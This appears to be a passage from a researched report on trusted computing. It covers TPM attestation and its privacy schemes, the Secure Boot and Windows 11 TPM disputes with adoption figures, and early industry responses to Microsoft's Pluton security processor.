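The objection does not apply when the owner and the service want the same thing. A company that checks its own laptops for tampering is the owner, and a customer may be glad if a bank notices a virus on their computer. Schoen accepted both uses and looked for a design that would keep them.

### Owner override

Some of the people developing trusted computing had asked EFF how to redesign it to mainly serve users, according to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Schoen proposed Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the PC tell the TPM to sign a value of the owner's choice in place of the true R.

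If a virus alters the startup software without the owner's knowledge, the owner does not use the override, so the TPM reports the true R and the bank notices the change. An owner who has deliberately installed Linux can use the override to make the TPM report an approved copy of Windows, and the bank cannot tell the difference. The virus cannot use the override because doing so requires someone to be physically present. A company keeps control of its employees' laptops because it owns them and holds the override password.

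The override would make attestation useless to anyone with reason to distrust the PC's owner. A game publisher couldn't rely on it to detect cheats, for example, because cheating players could have their PCs report that no cheats were running. Schoen acknowledged this loss. He also accepted that attestation could no longer stop volunteers in distributed computing projects from returning false results, or protect users from some of their own mistakes. A phone scammer could presumably talk a victim into using the override. Schoen argued that owners would lose nothing they already had, because existing PCs offered none of these protections. The same feature on a GPU would make attestation useless for export enforcement, because the smuggler would be the owner and could falsify the GPU's reports.

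Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) welcomed the owner override as a way to remove most of the harm of trusted computing while keeping most of the security. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reported that the TCG's member companies resisted the idea. The TPM standard never included it.

The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, writing for Stanford CIS (2003), compared the override with a law against the misuse of attestation. Such a law could allow checks for cheats while forbidding checks that only shut out a rival's software. Its weakness is that a company can present an anticompetitive rule as a security measure, as a court had already noted in the antitrust case against Microsoft. The override avoids the need to judge motives, but it also blocks good uses of attestation along with bad ones. Bechtold was unsure which approach was better.

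### How a chip can prove it is genuine without revealing which one it is

If a TPM signed every reply with its endorsement key, services could track it as they could track a Pentium III by its serial number, and the owner could not fake the reply. If all TPMs shared one key, services could not tell them apart, but stealing the key from one TPM would let anyone imitate a genuine one.

The TCG's first answer was an intermediary called a privacy certification authority. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes how it works. The TPM creates a new key pair to serve as an alias and sends the public half to the authority, using the endorsement key to show that the request is genuine. The authority checks its list of valid TPMs and certifies the alias, which the TPM then uses with the service. If someone steals and publishes an endorsement key, the authority removes it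 from the list. The authority can also refuse a TPM that requests suspiciously many aliases.

Safford had noted that an owner could choose a different authority for each alias. But each authority must always be online, yet be as secure as one that normally works offline. It also has records linking each alias to its TPM, so a leak would expose every owner who had used it.

Camenisch, a cryptographer at IBM, had designed a replacement with Brickell and Chen, called direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which the TCG adopted for version 1.2 of the TPM. DAA replaces the authority with an issuer that the TPM needs to contact only once.

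To join, the TPM generates a secret number f and sends the issuer a commitment, which fixes f without revealing it. The TPM uses its endorsement key to show that the commitment came from a genuine TPM. The issuer then signs the hidden f, and that signature becomes the TPM's certificate.

To sign a message for a service, the TPM and the rest of the PC produce a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the service that they hold a valid certificate for some f, but reveals neither the certificate nor f. The proof also covers the service's nonce and a tag:

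T = b^f mod p

Here p is a large prime number and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The base b is either random or derived from the service's name.

The service verifies the reply by checking the proof against the issuer's public key. If b is supposed to be derived from the service's name, the service also checks that it was derived correctly. The issuer takes no part in this step.

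To revoke a TPM whose secret, f, has leaked, services put f on a blacklist. Each service raises b to every f on the list and rejects a reply if any result matches its tag, T. If b stays the same, the service can also notice when one tag appears implausibly often, which suggests that many machines are sharing a stolen secret.

A small example shows how the tag protects privacy. Let p = 23 and f = 7, and suppose a shop's name gives b = 2 and a bank's gives b = 3. The shop always sees the tag 2^7 mod 23 = 13, so it recognizes a returning machine. The bank always sees 3^7 mod 23 = 2, so the two cannot match their records without finding f. Anyone could find f by trial and error when the numbers are this small, so Camenisch suggested a p of 1,632 bits.

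| Method | What the service learns | What the authority or issuer learns | Can they identify the TPM by pooling records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key alone | Which TPM replied | No third party takes part | The service already can |
| Privacy certification authority | An alias | Which TPM holds each alias | Yes |
| DAA with a random base | That a genuine TPM replied | Which TPMs have joined | No |
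| DAA with a base fixed for each service | The same, and whether that TPM has replied before | Which TPMs have joined | No |

Malicious software on the PC can still get around these protections by adding an identifier to every reply, and a dishonest issuer could mark TPMs by using a different public key for each one, unless someone compares the keys. DAA also does not address Schoen's objection, because a service can refuse every PC that runs unapproved software without knowing which PC it is.

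Anonymity would also make export enforcement harder. With a random base, one GPU in California could answer checks on behalf of a thousand that had gone to China. A fixed base would let the checker count chips and track each one by its tag, but not link a missing chip to the record of its sale.

### What became of Palladium and the TPM

Microsoft never shipped Palladium as first described. Anderson wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper in 2011 that the initiative "petered out after widespread opposition". He had helped lead that opposition, and he did not separate its effect from Microsoft's technical and commercial difficulties. Part of the idea survived in BitLocker, an encryption tool introduced with Windows Vista that can use the TPM to protect the disk's encryption key.

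The TPM did ship, but it was often turned off in the firmware. Owners who never turned it on had little reason to protest, and a service that required attestation would have excluded most of its customers. Leaving the TPM off by default postponed the dispute over who should control attestation but did not resolve it.

### The Secure Boot dispute

The next dispute was over Secure Boot, which blocks software on the PC itself. Unlike attestation, it sends nothing to an outsider, and it works without a TPM, but it also raises the question of who decides what a PC may run. On September 20, 2011, Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, wrote on his blog, mjg59, that PCs with the Windows 8 logo would have to ship with Secure Boot enabled. A PC with only Microsoft's and the PC maker's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux.

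Linux suppliers could sign their software, but they would have to persuade every PC maker to include their keys, and people who built their own versions would still be shut out. Garrett expected some makers to provide an off switch and others to omit it, and he thought it was too early to panic. Anderson was more alarmed, because even a Palladium PC could have run Linux, though without access to protected media.

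Microsoft answered within days. In *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, Mangefeste wrote that "the customer is in control of their PC" and showed a Samsung tablet with an option to turn off Secure Boot. But he left the decision to offer that option to PC makers. Garrett replied that Windows 8 certification did not require them to offer it, according to OSNews' *Microsoft Responds to Secure Boot*. In October the Free Software Foundation began a campaign against what it called "restricted boot". The Linux Foundation proposed that PCs ship without a master key, so that the owner or the first operating system could install one.

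Microsoft did not adopt that proposal, but it changed its certification rules. Williamson (2012), in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*, quoted the new rules in January. PCs with Intel-type processors still had to ship with Secure Boot on, but their makers now had to let a person at the machine turn it off or add keys for other operating systems. The rules forbade makers from allowing either on devices with ARM processors, the kind used in phones and most tablets.

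Williamson, a lawyer at the Software Freedom Law Center, gave three reasons for the difference between the PC and ARM rules. Microsoft had about 90 percent of the market for PC operating systems and had to worry about antitrust regulators, but it had only a tiny share of the mobile market. Many PC customers wanted to run Windows 7 or XP, which Secure Boot would have blocked, while ARM devices had no older versions to support. The PC rules also closely followed the recommendations of the industry forum that maintained the standard, and Intel was a founding member of that forum.

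The contrast suggests that protest alone was not enough. Microsoft met the critics' main demand where it also faced legal risk and inconvenience to its own customers. Without either pressure, it imposed the restriction they feared. The critics probably still helped, since Microsoft had left the off switch optional in September and required it only after they objected.

For owners of ordinary PCs, the dispute ended better than Garrett had expected. He told a conference in 2012 that they would be able to start Linux on certified machines (Edge 2012, in *LSS*). That December he released shim, a small signed program that PC firmware accepts and that then starts Linux. According to Slashdot's *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros*, Linux suppliers could use shim without each getting a key from Microsoft. Most Linux users therefore no longer needed to turn Secure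 Boot off, though their systems now started with Microsoft's approval.

By 2020, Microsoft's rules no longer guaranteed that owners could turn Secure Boot off. Manufacturers could leave out that option, and the option to add keys, on devices designed to always start in one Secure Boot configuration. Most PCs still let owners turn Secure Boot off, but some games now won't run if they do.

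## Did resistance to Windows 11's TPM 2.0 requirement change anything?

By 2021 nearly all new Windows PCs contained a TPM, but Windows ran without one and owners could leave it off. In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Campaigners have since helped win two extra years of security updates for older PCs, free for most home users, but Microsoft still requires the TPM.

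### What Windows 11 requires

Microsoft's *Windows 11 System Requirements* lists "Trusted Platform Module (TPM) version 2.0" alongside several other conditions. The processor must be on a list of approved models, and the firmware must support Secure Boot, although the owner doesn't have to turn it on. Anyone setting up the Home edition, or the Pro edition for personal use, also needs an internet connection and a Microsoft account. Of these conditions, only the account requirement, which is unrelated to the TPM, makes home users identify themselves to Microsoft.

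Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements and the PC Health Check* (2021) gives a security reason for each hardware rule. A TPM can hold the secret that replaces a password when someone signs in with a PIN or fingerprint, which makes the secret harder to steal. It can also tie a website login to one machine and hold the key to an encrypted disk, which protects the files on a lost laptop. Microsoft chose version 2.0 over 1.2 because it supports stronger cryptography. Secure Boot stops malicious code that would otherwise run before Windows and disable its defenses. The approved processors support virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest.

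These reasons make sense, but Microsoft's figures don't show how much the TPM adds. *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) credits a combination of five protections with cutting malware by 60 percent on tested devices. *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025) cites a 62 percent drop in security incidents. That figure comes from a survey Microsoft commissioned, and it compares new Windows 11 PCs with Windows 10 devices, so newer hardware may explain part of the drop.

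Microsoft also argued that older PCs were less reliable. Test machines that did not meet the requirements had 52 percent more crashes in the core of Windows than those that did, which were 99.8 percent crash-free. If both figures count the same crashes, the rate was only about 0.3 percent on machines that did not meet the requirements, compared with about 0.2 percent on those that did.

The TPM's ability to attest was publicly known. Microsoft's *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* (2021) presented it as a feature for organizations, though home users got the same capability.

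### Which rule excluded the most PCs?

Windows 11's list of supported processors excluded more PCs than its TPM 2.0 requirement did. Microsoft approved Intel processors from the eighth generation onward, which went on sale in 2017, and AMD processors with the Zen 2 design or later. According to Microsoft, every supported processor has an embedded TPM, so a PC that passes the processor test can usually meet the TPM rule too, though its owner may have to turn the TPM on. But many PCs with a TPM 2.0 fail the processor test, because Microsoft had required TPM 2.0 in most new PCs since 2016, when Intel was still selling older generations.

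Lansweeper, a company whose software keeps inventories of business computers, measured how many PCs met each Windows 11 hardware requirement. TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses* reports that the first audit covered about 30 million devices in 60,000 organizations. BetaNews' *Over half of enterprise workstations can't run Windows 11* gives the detailed results of that audit, and htxt gives those for 2022. Lansweeper published the third round itself in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023).

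| Year | Processor not on the list | TPM failed the test | No TPM, or TPM turned off | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 55% | 19% | 28% | BetaNews |
| 2022 | 42.7% | Over 15% | 20% | htxt |
| 2023 | 32.4% | Just under 9% | 16.4% | Dochy |

The TPM columns overstate the obstacle because they include machines whose owners only had to change a firmware setting. In 2023 Lansweeper called 67.57 percent of workstations eligible for the upgrade, exactly the share that passed the processor test. The processor list therefore set the limit, although TechRadar blamed the TPM in its headline.

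Estimates of how many PCs the rules excluded worldwide are much rougher. *The end of Windows 10 support*, by the market research firm Canalys, predicted that 240 million PCs, "roughly a fifth" of the total, would become waste because they could not run Windows 11, but it did not explain how it reached that share. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organization, estimated 400 million. Resource Recycling reported in 2023 that this was based on about 1 billion devices running Windows 10 and about 40 percent of PCs in use being unable to upgrade. That percentage is close to Lansweeper's result for 2022, which fell by ten points within a year as companies replaced old machines. But 404 Media's *The End of Windows 10 Support Is an E-Waste Disaster* shows that PIRG was still using the 400 million figure when free support ended in October 2025.

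*Response to Microsoft's Letter* (2025), from Euroconsumers, a European alliance of consumer groups, cites a blog for a third estimate, that over 850 million Windows 10 devices could not upgrade. This cannot be right, because Consumer Reports (2025), the American product-testing organization, calculated that only about 647 million people were using Windows 10 at all. Euroconsumers' own survey, which is more useful, found that 22 percent of consumers still ran Windows on a PC from 2017 or earlier. That share of the 1.4 billion devices that Microsoft says run Windows is about 308 million, near the middle of the 200 to 400 million range that Consumer Reports quotes.

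### What did people object to?

Most of the organized criticism concerned cost and waste. In an open letter to Microsoft's chief executive in September 2025, Consumer Reports complained that owners of excluded PCs had to pay $30 for a year of updates, spend hundreds of dollars on a new computer, or go without protection. It noted that shops still sold incompatible PCs in 2022 and 2023. Its survey of more than 100,000 computer owners suggested that people expect a PC to last, since over 95 percent of the machines they had bought since 2019, and had owned for up to five years, were still in use. Consumer Reports called it hypocritical to promote Windows 11 as a security upgrade while leaving hundreds of millions of older machines exposed.

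PIRG and Euroconsumers focused more on electronic waste. PIRG's first petition, in 2023, drew 20,000 signatures, compared with the about 400 million PCs that PIRG thought the rules would exclude. Its second, in September 2025, had the support of over 16,000 consumers, 382 repair shops and nonprofit organizations, and 83 politicians, according to heise online's *US petition calls for free security updates for Windows 10*.

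Other complaints were about unwanted change. Owners had come to expect that a working PC would run the next version of Windows, and Microsoft gave them four years' notice that it might not. Euroconsumers noted that Microsoft had supported Windows 7 for eight years after its successor appeared, and Windows XP for seven. Lawrence Klein, a Californian whose laptops could not run Windows 11, sued Microsoft in August 2025. He alleged that the company was ending support for Windows 10 to push customers toward new PCs built for its AI products.

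Within days of the announcement, the security researchers' blog secret.club (2021) raised the older fear of losing control of the PC. It argued that the requirement served "to protect the PC against you, its owner", which is close to what Anderson and Schoen had argued nearly twenty years earlier. It also said that Intel's existing Boot Guard feature already defended well against firmware attacks, and it urged readers to look into Microsoft's forthcoming Pluton chip.

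Privacy came up mainly in connection with the Microsoft account. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* says that people must sign in with an account to receive the extra updates, even if they pay. One of the free options also requires syncing PC settings with Microsoft. People who stayed on Windows 10 to avoid the account requirement therefore faced it again when they sought security updates. Consumer Reports and Euroconsumers both criticized Microsoft for tying updates to its other services, but more on grounds of fair competition than privacy.

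Neither organization mentioned attestation in its letter. Consumer Reports named the TPM once, as hardware that older PCs lacked, and Euroconsumers did not name it. PIRG's reported complaints also concern waste, cost and short product lives. Among the critics described here, only secret.club objected to what the TPM might do to the PC's owner. No one seems to have polled ordinary Windows users about attestation, so the share who worried about it is unknown, but that worry did not drive the public campaigns.

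The rule itself helps explain this. The owners with the strongest grievance had PCs that Windows 11 rejected, often with no usable TPM, so attestation could hardly affect them. Owners of newer PCs received a free upgrade and had little reason to notice the TPM. The Pentium III's serial number was a clearer target because Intel had openly promoted it for identifying people online. The Windows 11 dispute is therefore weak evidence that the public accepts attestation, since most people never considered it.

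### What Microsoft conceded

Microsoft made its only official change to the hardware rules before Windows 11 went on sale. In June 2021 it withdrew its compatibility checker, which had not properly explained why a PC failed, and promised to test seventh-generation Intel and first-generation AMD Zen processors. In August it approved a few of the Intel models but none of the AMD ones, and kept every other requirement.

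Microsoft also let people install Windows 11 manually on PCs with unapproved processors, and others found ways around the remaining checks. Dochy warned that such machines might not receive future updates. There is no reliable count of these installations, but they probably weakened the protest somewhat by letting the most technically skilled critics avoid the rule.

In December 2024, ten months before free support for Windows 10 was due to end, Microsoft ruled out dropping the TPM requirement. *TPM 2.0* (Hosking, 2024), a Microsoft blog post for companies' IT staff, called the TPM a "non-negotiable standard for the future of Windows". Hosking cited stronger encryption and the isolation of keys from the main processor, and did not mention any protest. He told administrators not to disable the TPM check, and listed attestation only as something a company could use on its own devices. Engadget's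 *Microsoft confirms the Windows 11 TPM security requirement isn't going anywhere* took his wording as a sign that Microsoft would get stricter about workarounds.

Microsoft conceded more on updates for Windows 10. In December 2023 it announced that customers could pay for security updates after October 2025. PIRG credits its first petition, delivered about two months earlier. The timing fits, but Canalys noted that Microsoft had sold similar updates for Windows 7 and 8.1, so a paid program was likely anyway. The offer to individuals was new. Microsoft announced it in October 2024, priced it at $30 for a year, and called it a first. In June 2025 it added two free options: syncing PC settings to Microsoft's cloud, or redeeming 1,000 points from its Rewards program, which people earn by using products such as Bing.

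Campaigners had their clearest win in Europe. On July 29, 2025, Euroconsumers wrote to Microsoft arguing that these conditions might breach the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can favor their own services. By late September, Microsoft had agreed to drop both conditions in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Microsoft also lists Switzerland among the countries that get the EEA terms. Tom's Guide reported that Microsoft had given in to pressure from the group.

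Consumer Reports made much the same complaint about the conditions in the same month, but Microsoft kept them in the United States. Euroconsumers represented similar consumers, and the main difference was that it could cite a law that carries large fines. Legal risk had also shaped Microsoft's concession on Secure Boot. The European concession covered only updates, and Microsoft's requirements page lists no exemption from the TPM rule for any country.

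The second extension applied worldwide. On June 25, 2026, Microsoft added a note to its year-old blog post saying that updates for personal PCs would continue until October 12, 2027, to give customers more time to move. In *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, Gelling (2026) claimed this as a victory for the campaign by the New Zealand consumer group Consumer NZ. He suggested that Microsoft feared a public relations disaster if it abandoned the 28 percent of Windows PCs still on Windows 10.

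Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse*, and James (2026), in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*, instead link the decision to a memory shortage that was pushing up PC prices. Microsoft's plan depended on people replacing their old PCs, and the shortage made that harder. The campaigns had kept the issue in the news, but Microsoft had not granted the longer extension they asked for in 2025. Prices and the number of people still using Windows 10 had more to do with the timing than the campaigns did.

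Businesses received no such relief. Microsoft charges them $61 per device for the first year of updates, and the price rises each year. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributed a new round of upgrades mainly to this rising cost.

### How quickly did people move to Windows 11?

Windows 11 went on sale in October 2021 and spread slowly at first. Two years later, it ran on only about 8 percent of the devices in Lansweeper's audit. Adoption sped up as the end of Windows 10 support approached. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2025) put Windows 11 at 60.1 percent of business devices in September 2025, up 26.3 percentage points since January.

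StatCounter, which estimates market shares from web traffic, also covers home PCs. Its figure for Windows 11's share of Windows PCs rose from 53.5 percent in July 2025 to 68.9 percent in July 2026, according to DoNews' *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首*. DoNews' *Windows 10市场份额回升至28.1%，Win11微降至69.92%* reported a peak of 71.8 percent in May 2026. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put the share at over 70 percent on the system's fifth anniversary in October 2026.

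Gamers moved to Windows 11 at about the same rate. Its share was above 70% in the June 2026 hardware survey by Steam, the largest online store for PC games (Hales, 2026, *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*).

| Date | Windows 11 share | Measured among | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 2.6% | Business devices | Dochy |
| September 2023 | 8.4% | Business devices | Dochy |
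| January 2025 | 33.8% | Business devices | Dochy |
| July 2025 | 53.5% | Web traffic from Windows PCs | DoNews |
| September 2025 | 60.1% | Business devices | Dochy |
| May 2026 | 71.8% | Web traffic from Windows PCs | DoNews |
| June 2026 | Over 70% | Steam users | Hales |
| July 2026 | 68.9% | Web traffic from Windows PCs | DoNews |
| October 2026 | Over 70% | Windows PCs | Le Comptoir du Hardware |

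These sources do not form one continuous series. Lansweeper's sample shrank from about 33 million devices in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, and its 2023 shares include servers. StatCounter counts visits to websites that carry its code, so a PC in constant use counts for more than one turned on once a week.

StatCounter's monthly changes can also be implausible. Its figure for Windows 10's share rose by more than three percentage points between July and August 2025, two months before free support ended. Across 1.4 billion devices, that would mean over 40 million PCs went back to Windows 10 in a month. The fall in Windows 11's share after May 2026 is about as large and equally suspect. The rise in Windows 11's share over several years is too big to be an error of this kind.

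Dell, one of the largest PC makers, gave the best-known account of the slow start. In November 2025 its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, told investors that the move to Windows 11 was 10 to 12 points behind where the move to Windows 10 had been at the same stage. He estimated that 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not upgraded, and that another 500 million could not run it. These are round numbers from a company that hopes to sell replacements for those PCs. Their total also far exceeds the 647 million Windows 10 users that Consumer Reports had calculated two months earlier.

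Clarke's split between PCs that can and cannot run Windows 11 is more informative than his totals. Owners of PCs that could not upgrade were not resisting, because their PCs did not meet the requirements. Owners of capable PCs chose to wait, but their PCs already had a TPM, so waiting did not avoid it. They may have disliked the new design, worried about old programs or ignored the notices. Slow adoption is therefore very weak evidence of opposition to the TPM, and even weaker evidence of opposition to attestation.

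Moving to Linux would be a stronger sign of resistance, because it means giving up Windows altogether. Figures that compare only Windows versions miss this move, since a PC that switches to Linux drops out of the count. Comparisons of whole operating systems show no large shift. PurePC's *Windows 11 wciąż liderem* (2026) describes Linux and macOS as far behind Windows in StatCounter's figures for October 2026. Hales reported that Linux's share slipped slightly in June 2026 on Steam, where users are more likely than most to have the skills to switch.

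### Why the rule survived

Most campaigners never asked Microsoft to drop the TPM rule. Consumer Reports wanted free updates for PCs that could not upgrade, and it also urged Microsoft to entice more people to leave Windows 10. Euroconsumers wanted a longer extension. Microsoft could meet much of this demand cheaply because it was already producing the updates for business customers. Dropping the TPM rule would have meant giving up protections that Microsoft wanted every Windows program to be able to rely on.

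The number of excluded PCs was also shrinking without any concession from Microsoft. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of business PCs that failed the processor test fell from about 55 percent to 32 percent, mostly because new machines replaced old ones. The new machines had TPMs, so their owners had less reason to protest. Intel didn't have this advantage in 1999, because its new processors introduced the serial number that people objected to.

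PC makers had little reason to oppose Microsoft either, because the Windows 11 rules gave them a way to sell new PCs. Canalys expected the PC market to grow by 8 percent in 2024 after a difficult year, partly because customers would replace old machines to move to Windows 11.

Owners had few good alternatives to Windows 11. Switching to a Mac required buying a new computer, and switching to Linux required learning a new system and perhaps losing some programs. Staying on Windows 10 was free, but until Microsoft extended the updates, it meant accepting a growing security risk after a fixed date. A gaming GPU has no equivalent deadline, since an old card keeps rendering games.

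The requirement has also reduced the number of customers that a bank or other service would lose by demanding attestation. By late 2026 more than 70 percent of Windows PCs ran a version of Windows that officially requires a TPM, and many of the rest had one too. Microsoft achieved this by putting the TPM into new PCs for five years before Windows depended on it. A chipmaker could likewise build a location feature into several generations of graphics cards before any law or program used it.

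## Why did PC makers hold back Microsoft Pluton, and how widely is it used now?

Microsoft announced Pluton in November 2020, seven months before it said that Windows 11 would require a TPM. Its partners were AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which make nearly all the processors in Windows PCs. Even so, adoption was slow at first. In 2022 Lenovo turned Pluton off in its first laptops that had it, Dell declined to use it in business PCs, and Intel left it out of its new processors. By 2025 all three chipmakers were building it in, Dell was selling laptops that had it, and one class of new PCs shipped with it turned on. Commercial interests explain most of the slow start and the later recovery.

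### What Pluton adds to a TPM

A separate TPM exchanges data with the processor over a bus, a set of wires on the motherboard. When a laptop with an encrypted disk starts, the TPM sends the disk's key across the bus. A thief who steals the laptop and attaches a probe to the wires can copy the key and read the disk. An attacker who can alter the signals might also send the TPM false fingerprints, so that its running value R looks right after malicious software has started. Microsoft proposed moving the security processor inside the main one, which leaves no exposed wires to tap.

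That step alone was not new, because many processors already contained a firmware TPM, which also has no external bus. Pluton differs in its isolated hardware and Microsoft-written software. *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (Sakib, 2025) describes a small processor core with its own memory, random number generator and cryptographic circuits. The core starts from fixed code, checks the Pluton firmware and loads it into its private memory. The main processor can send it requests only through one narrow interface, so malware that has taken over Windows still cannot read the keys. In 2020 Microsoft promised to hide the keys even from Pluton's own firmware, but according to Sakib, only chips with suitable key storage have that protection.

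Microsoft delivers Pluton's firmware updates through Windows, whereas updates to security firmware usually come from several suppliers and never reach many PCs. According to Microsoft, Pluton loads firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard when the PC starts, and Windows then loads a newer version if available. Since 2024, Pluton's firmware on new AMD and Intel systems has used Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. According to Microsoft's 2019 figures, such errors accounted for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it catalogued.

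### Why the same design worries critics

Microsoft first used Pluton in the Xbox One console in 2013, and later in Azure Sphere, its security platform for internet-connected devices. A console's owner is the person most likely to attack its hardware, since they may want to run copied games, while a laptop's attacker is more likely to be a thief. Both have physical access to the machine and the chip cannot distinguish between them, so a design that keeps a thief out of the chip also keeps the owner out.

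The same is true of updates. Pluton accepts only firmware that Microsoft has authorized, which blocks malicious code but also any unauthorized version an owner might prefer. It also rejects old versions with known flaws, so an owner who dislikes an update may be unable to undo it. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a secured MCU* explains that Pluton in Azure Sphere chips creates a key pair only for attestation and never shows the private key to software. A service can trust the chip's answer because the owner cannot change it, and Schoen objected to attestation in 2003 because owners lacked that control.

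Doctorow (2022), in *The battle for Ring Zero*, criticized sealed security chips without naming Pluton, in the month that Lenovo announced its first Pluton laptops. He asked what owners could do if a manufacturer, a government or a criminal turned such a chip against them, since they could neither see nor stop its programs. He also argued that a chip no one can patch keeps its flaws forever, while one that accepts patches gives attackers a way to add new flaws. Microsoft made Pluton patchable, so owners depend on the company to protect its signing keys and use them well. Doctorow conceded that companies had only rarely abused the partial versions of this technology already in use.

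### What PC makers did in 2022

On January 4, 2022, Microsoft's *CES 2022* (2022) introduced the first Pluton PCs, Lenovo's ThinkPad Z13 and Z16, which used AMD's Ryzen 6000 processors. It said PC makers could use Pluton as the TPM or for other security tasks, or ship it turned off.

Lenovo shipped Pluton turned off, but customers could turn it on. Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft’s Pluton Processor by Default* quotes the company's list of affected 2022 models, all with AMD 6000-series processors: the ThinkPad Z13, Z16, T14, T16, T14s, P16s and X13. Windows Central's *Why Dell and Lenovo aren't using Microsoft Pluton for security* reports that Lenovo's Intel ThinkPads would not support Pluton at launch, but that a ThinkPad with a Qualcomm processor would include it.

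Dell said that Pluton "does not align with Dell's approach to hardware security" or with the requirements of its most secure commercial PCs. It promised to keep evaluating the technology, and its statement did not rule out Pluton in home PCs. Intel's 12th-generation processors did not include Pluton, so PC makers could not enable or disable it in machines that used them.

Unlike Lenovo, Acer turned Pluton on at the factory in laptops with the same generation of AMD processors. In May it launched the TravelMate P4 and TravelMate Spin P4 business laptops, which Microsoft (2022) called the first to ship with Pluton on. AMD had let PC makers choose by including an on-off setting in the sample firmware it gives them.

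### Was it protest or rivalry?

The main evidence that protest influenced Lenovo is that it made its statement soon after the announcement set off complaints online. Notebookcheck wrote that Lenovo "felt the need to clarify" that Pluton would be optional, and ITdaily said the company was reassuring users who feared being tied to Windows. These are journalists' interpretations, and Lenovo gave no reason in its quoted statement. Microsoft had offered the off setting in its first announcement of the laptops, so Lenovo may have chosen it before anyone complained.

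Few customers seem to have pressed Lenovo or Dell about Pluton. In CRN's *Microsoft Pluton Is Getting Hammered By Intel vPro*, the computer reseller Joshua Boyd said that most of his clients had "never even heard of Pluton", and several other resellers didn't know enough to comment. Boyd also said that people trusted Intel more on privacy, so distrust of Microsoft may have played some part.

There is better evidence of rivalry. Intel sold vPro, a package of security and management features built into its processors for business PCs, and was extending it to smaller companies. Stephanie Hallford, the head of that business, dismissed Pluton, saying "it's really no competition there". Intel also told CRN that its firmware TPM had offered equivalent security for nine years. That was a fair claim about the exposed bus, but Intel's product did not give Microsoft control of the firmware. Intel already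 did the job Pluton was meant to do, so it had little to gain by giving Microsoft a place inside its processors.

Dell also had its own security products to sell. TechRadar's *Sorry Microsoft, Dell isn't bothered about the Pluton security chip* linked Dell's decision not to use Pluton to its absence from Intel's new processors. That explains why Dell's Intel models lacked Pluton, but Dell could have bought AMD processors that included it, as Acer did.

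Caution is a likelier reason for Lenovo's decision to leave Pluton off than rivalry with vPro, which can't explain it because these ThinkPads had AMD processors. Windows 11 requires a TPM, so a ThinkPad with Pluton off must have had another TPM, and Lenovo gave up little by using it. Turning Pluton on carried some risk. Microsoft warns that changing a PC's TPM can lock the owner out of an encrypted disk and stop PIN or fingerprint sign-in until the owner sets it up again. Microsoft also did not yet support Pluton on Linux, which some ThinkPad customers use. Lenovo would have had to handle any complaints about a feature that few buyers had asked for.

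### Did Pluton threaten software freedom?

Matthew Garrett, the Linux developer who had raised the alarm about Secure Boot in 2011, was much less worried about Pluton. In January 2022 he called fears that it would lock PCs to Windows "understandable but misplaced", in a post quoted by OSNews. He argued that Microsoft didn't need Pluton for attestation or for blocking unapproved programs, because PCs with TPMs had been capable of attestation for two decades and an ordinary Windows update could already block programs.

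Critics on Hacker News replied that once nearly all PCs could attest, services could refuse the rest. Another participant answered that this was a reason to worry about Windows 11's TPM requirement, which applied with or without Pluton. The same person noted that an owner could defeat attestation by forwarding the challenge to an approved PC, which a smuggler could also do.

Microsoft had published few technical details by then, so Garrett's first verdict was partly guesswork. He later tested a ThinkPad Z13 and reported the results in *Quick update on Pluton and Linux* (mjg59, 2022). Lenovo shipped the laptop with Pluton turned off. In that state, the operating system could not see Pluton, its Windows drivers did not load, and Garrett found no obvious way for Microsoft to update it. He could not rule out a hidden way to turn it back on, but he saw no code for one in Windows.

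With Pluton enabled, the laptop presented two devices to the operating system. One was a TPM that needed an unusual start command, and Garrett wrote a patch that made it work with Linux. The other was not a TPM, and its functions remained unclear because he found no programs that used it. It appeared to act only on commands from the operating system. New firmware also had to come through the operating system, so Linux users could decline it.

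These tests are good evidence against the fear that Pluton could secretly control a Linux PC, though they covered only one AMD model. They are less reassuring for Windows users, because Windows loads the new firmware itself. But these users already depend on Microsoft for the whole operating system, so the added risk is mostly that code inside Pluton is harder for outsiders to inspect.

heise online's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* reports this last criticism from security experts. They consider a TPM 2.0 especially trustworthy because it does only what its public specification describes, while Microsoft has never fully documented Pluton. The article also infers that Pluton must be able to contact Microsoft's servers by itself, because it can update before Windows starts. Microsoft's description doesn't support that inference. The PC can store an update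 in the flash chip and load it at the next start, with no need for Pluton to go online.

The writer Gabriel Sieben raised a more specific fear in a July 2022 essay quoted in TuxDigital's *The dangers of Microsoft Pluton*. Sieben imagined a company storing a document in Microsoft's cloud, which would use Pluton to establish who wrote it and then encrypt each copy so that only an approved colleague's PC could open it. This would give Microsoft's customers strong control over their files and make leaks, including those by whistleblowers, much harder. An ordinary TPM can also hold a key for such a system, so Pluton would mainly make the system easier to run across many PCs, because Microsoft maintains the firmware on all of them.

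### The laptops that started only Windows

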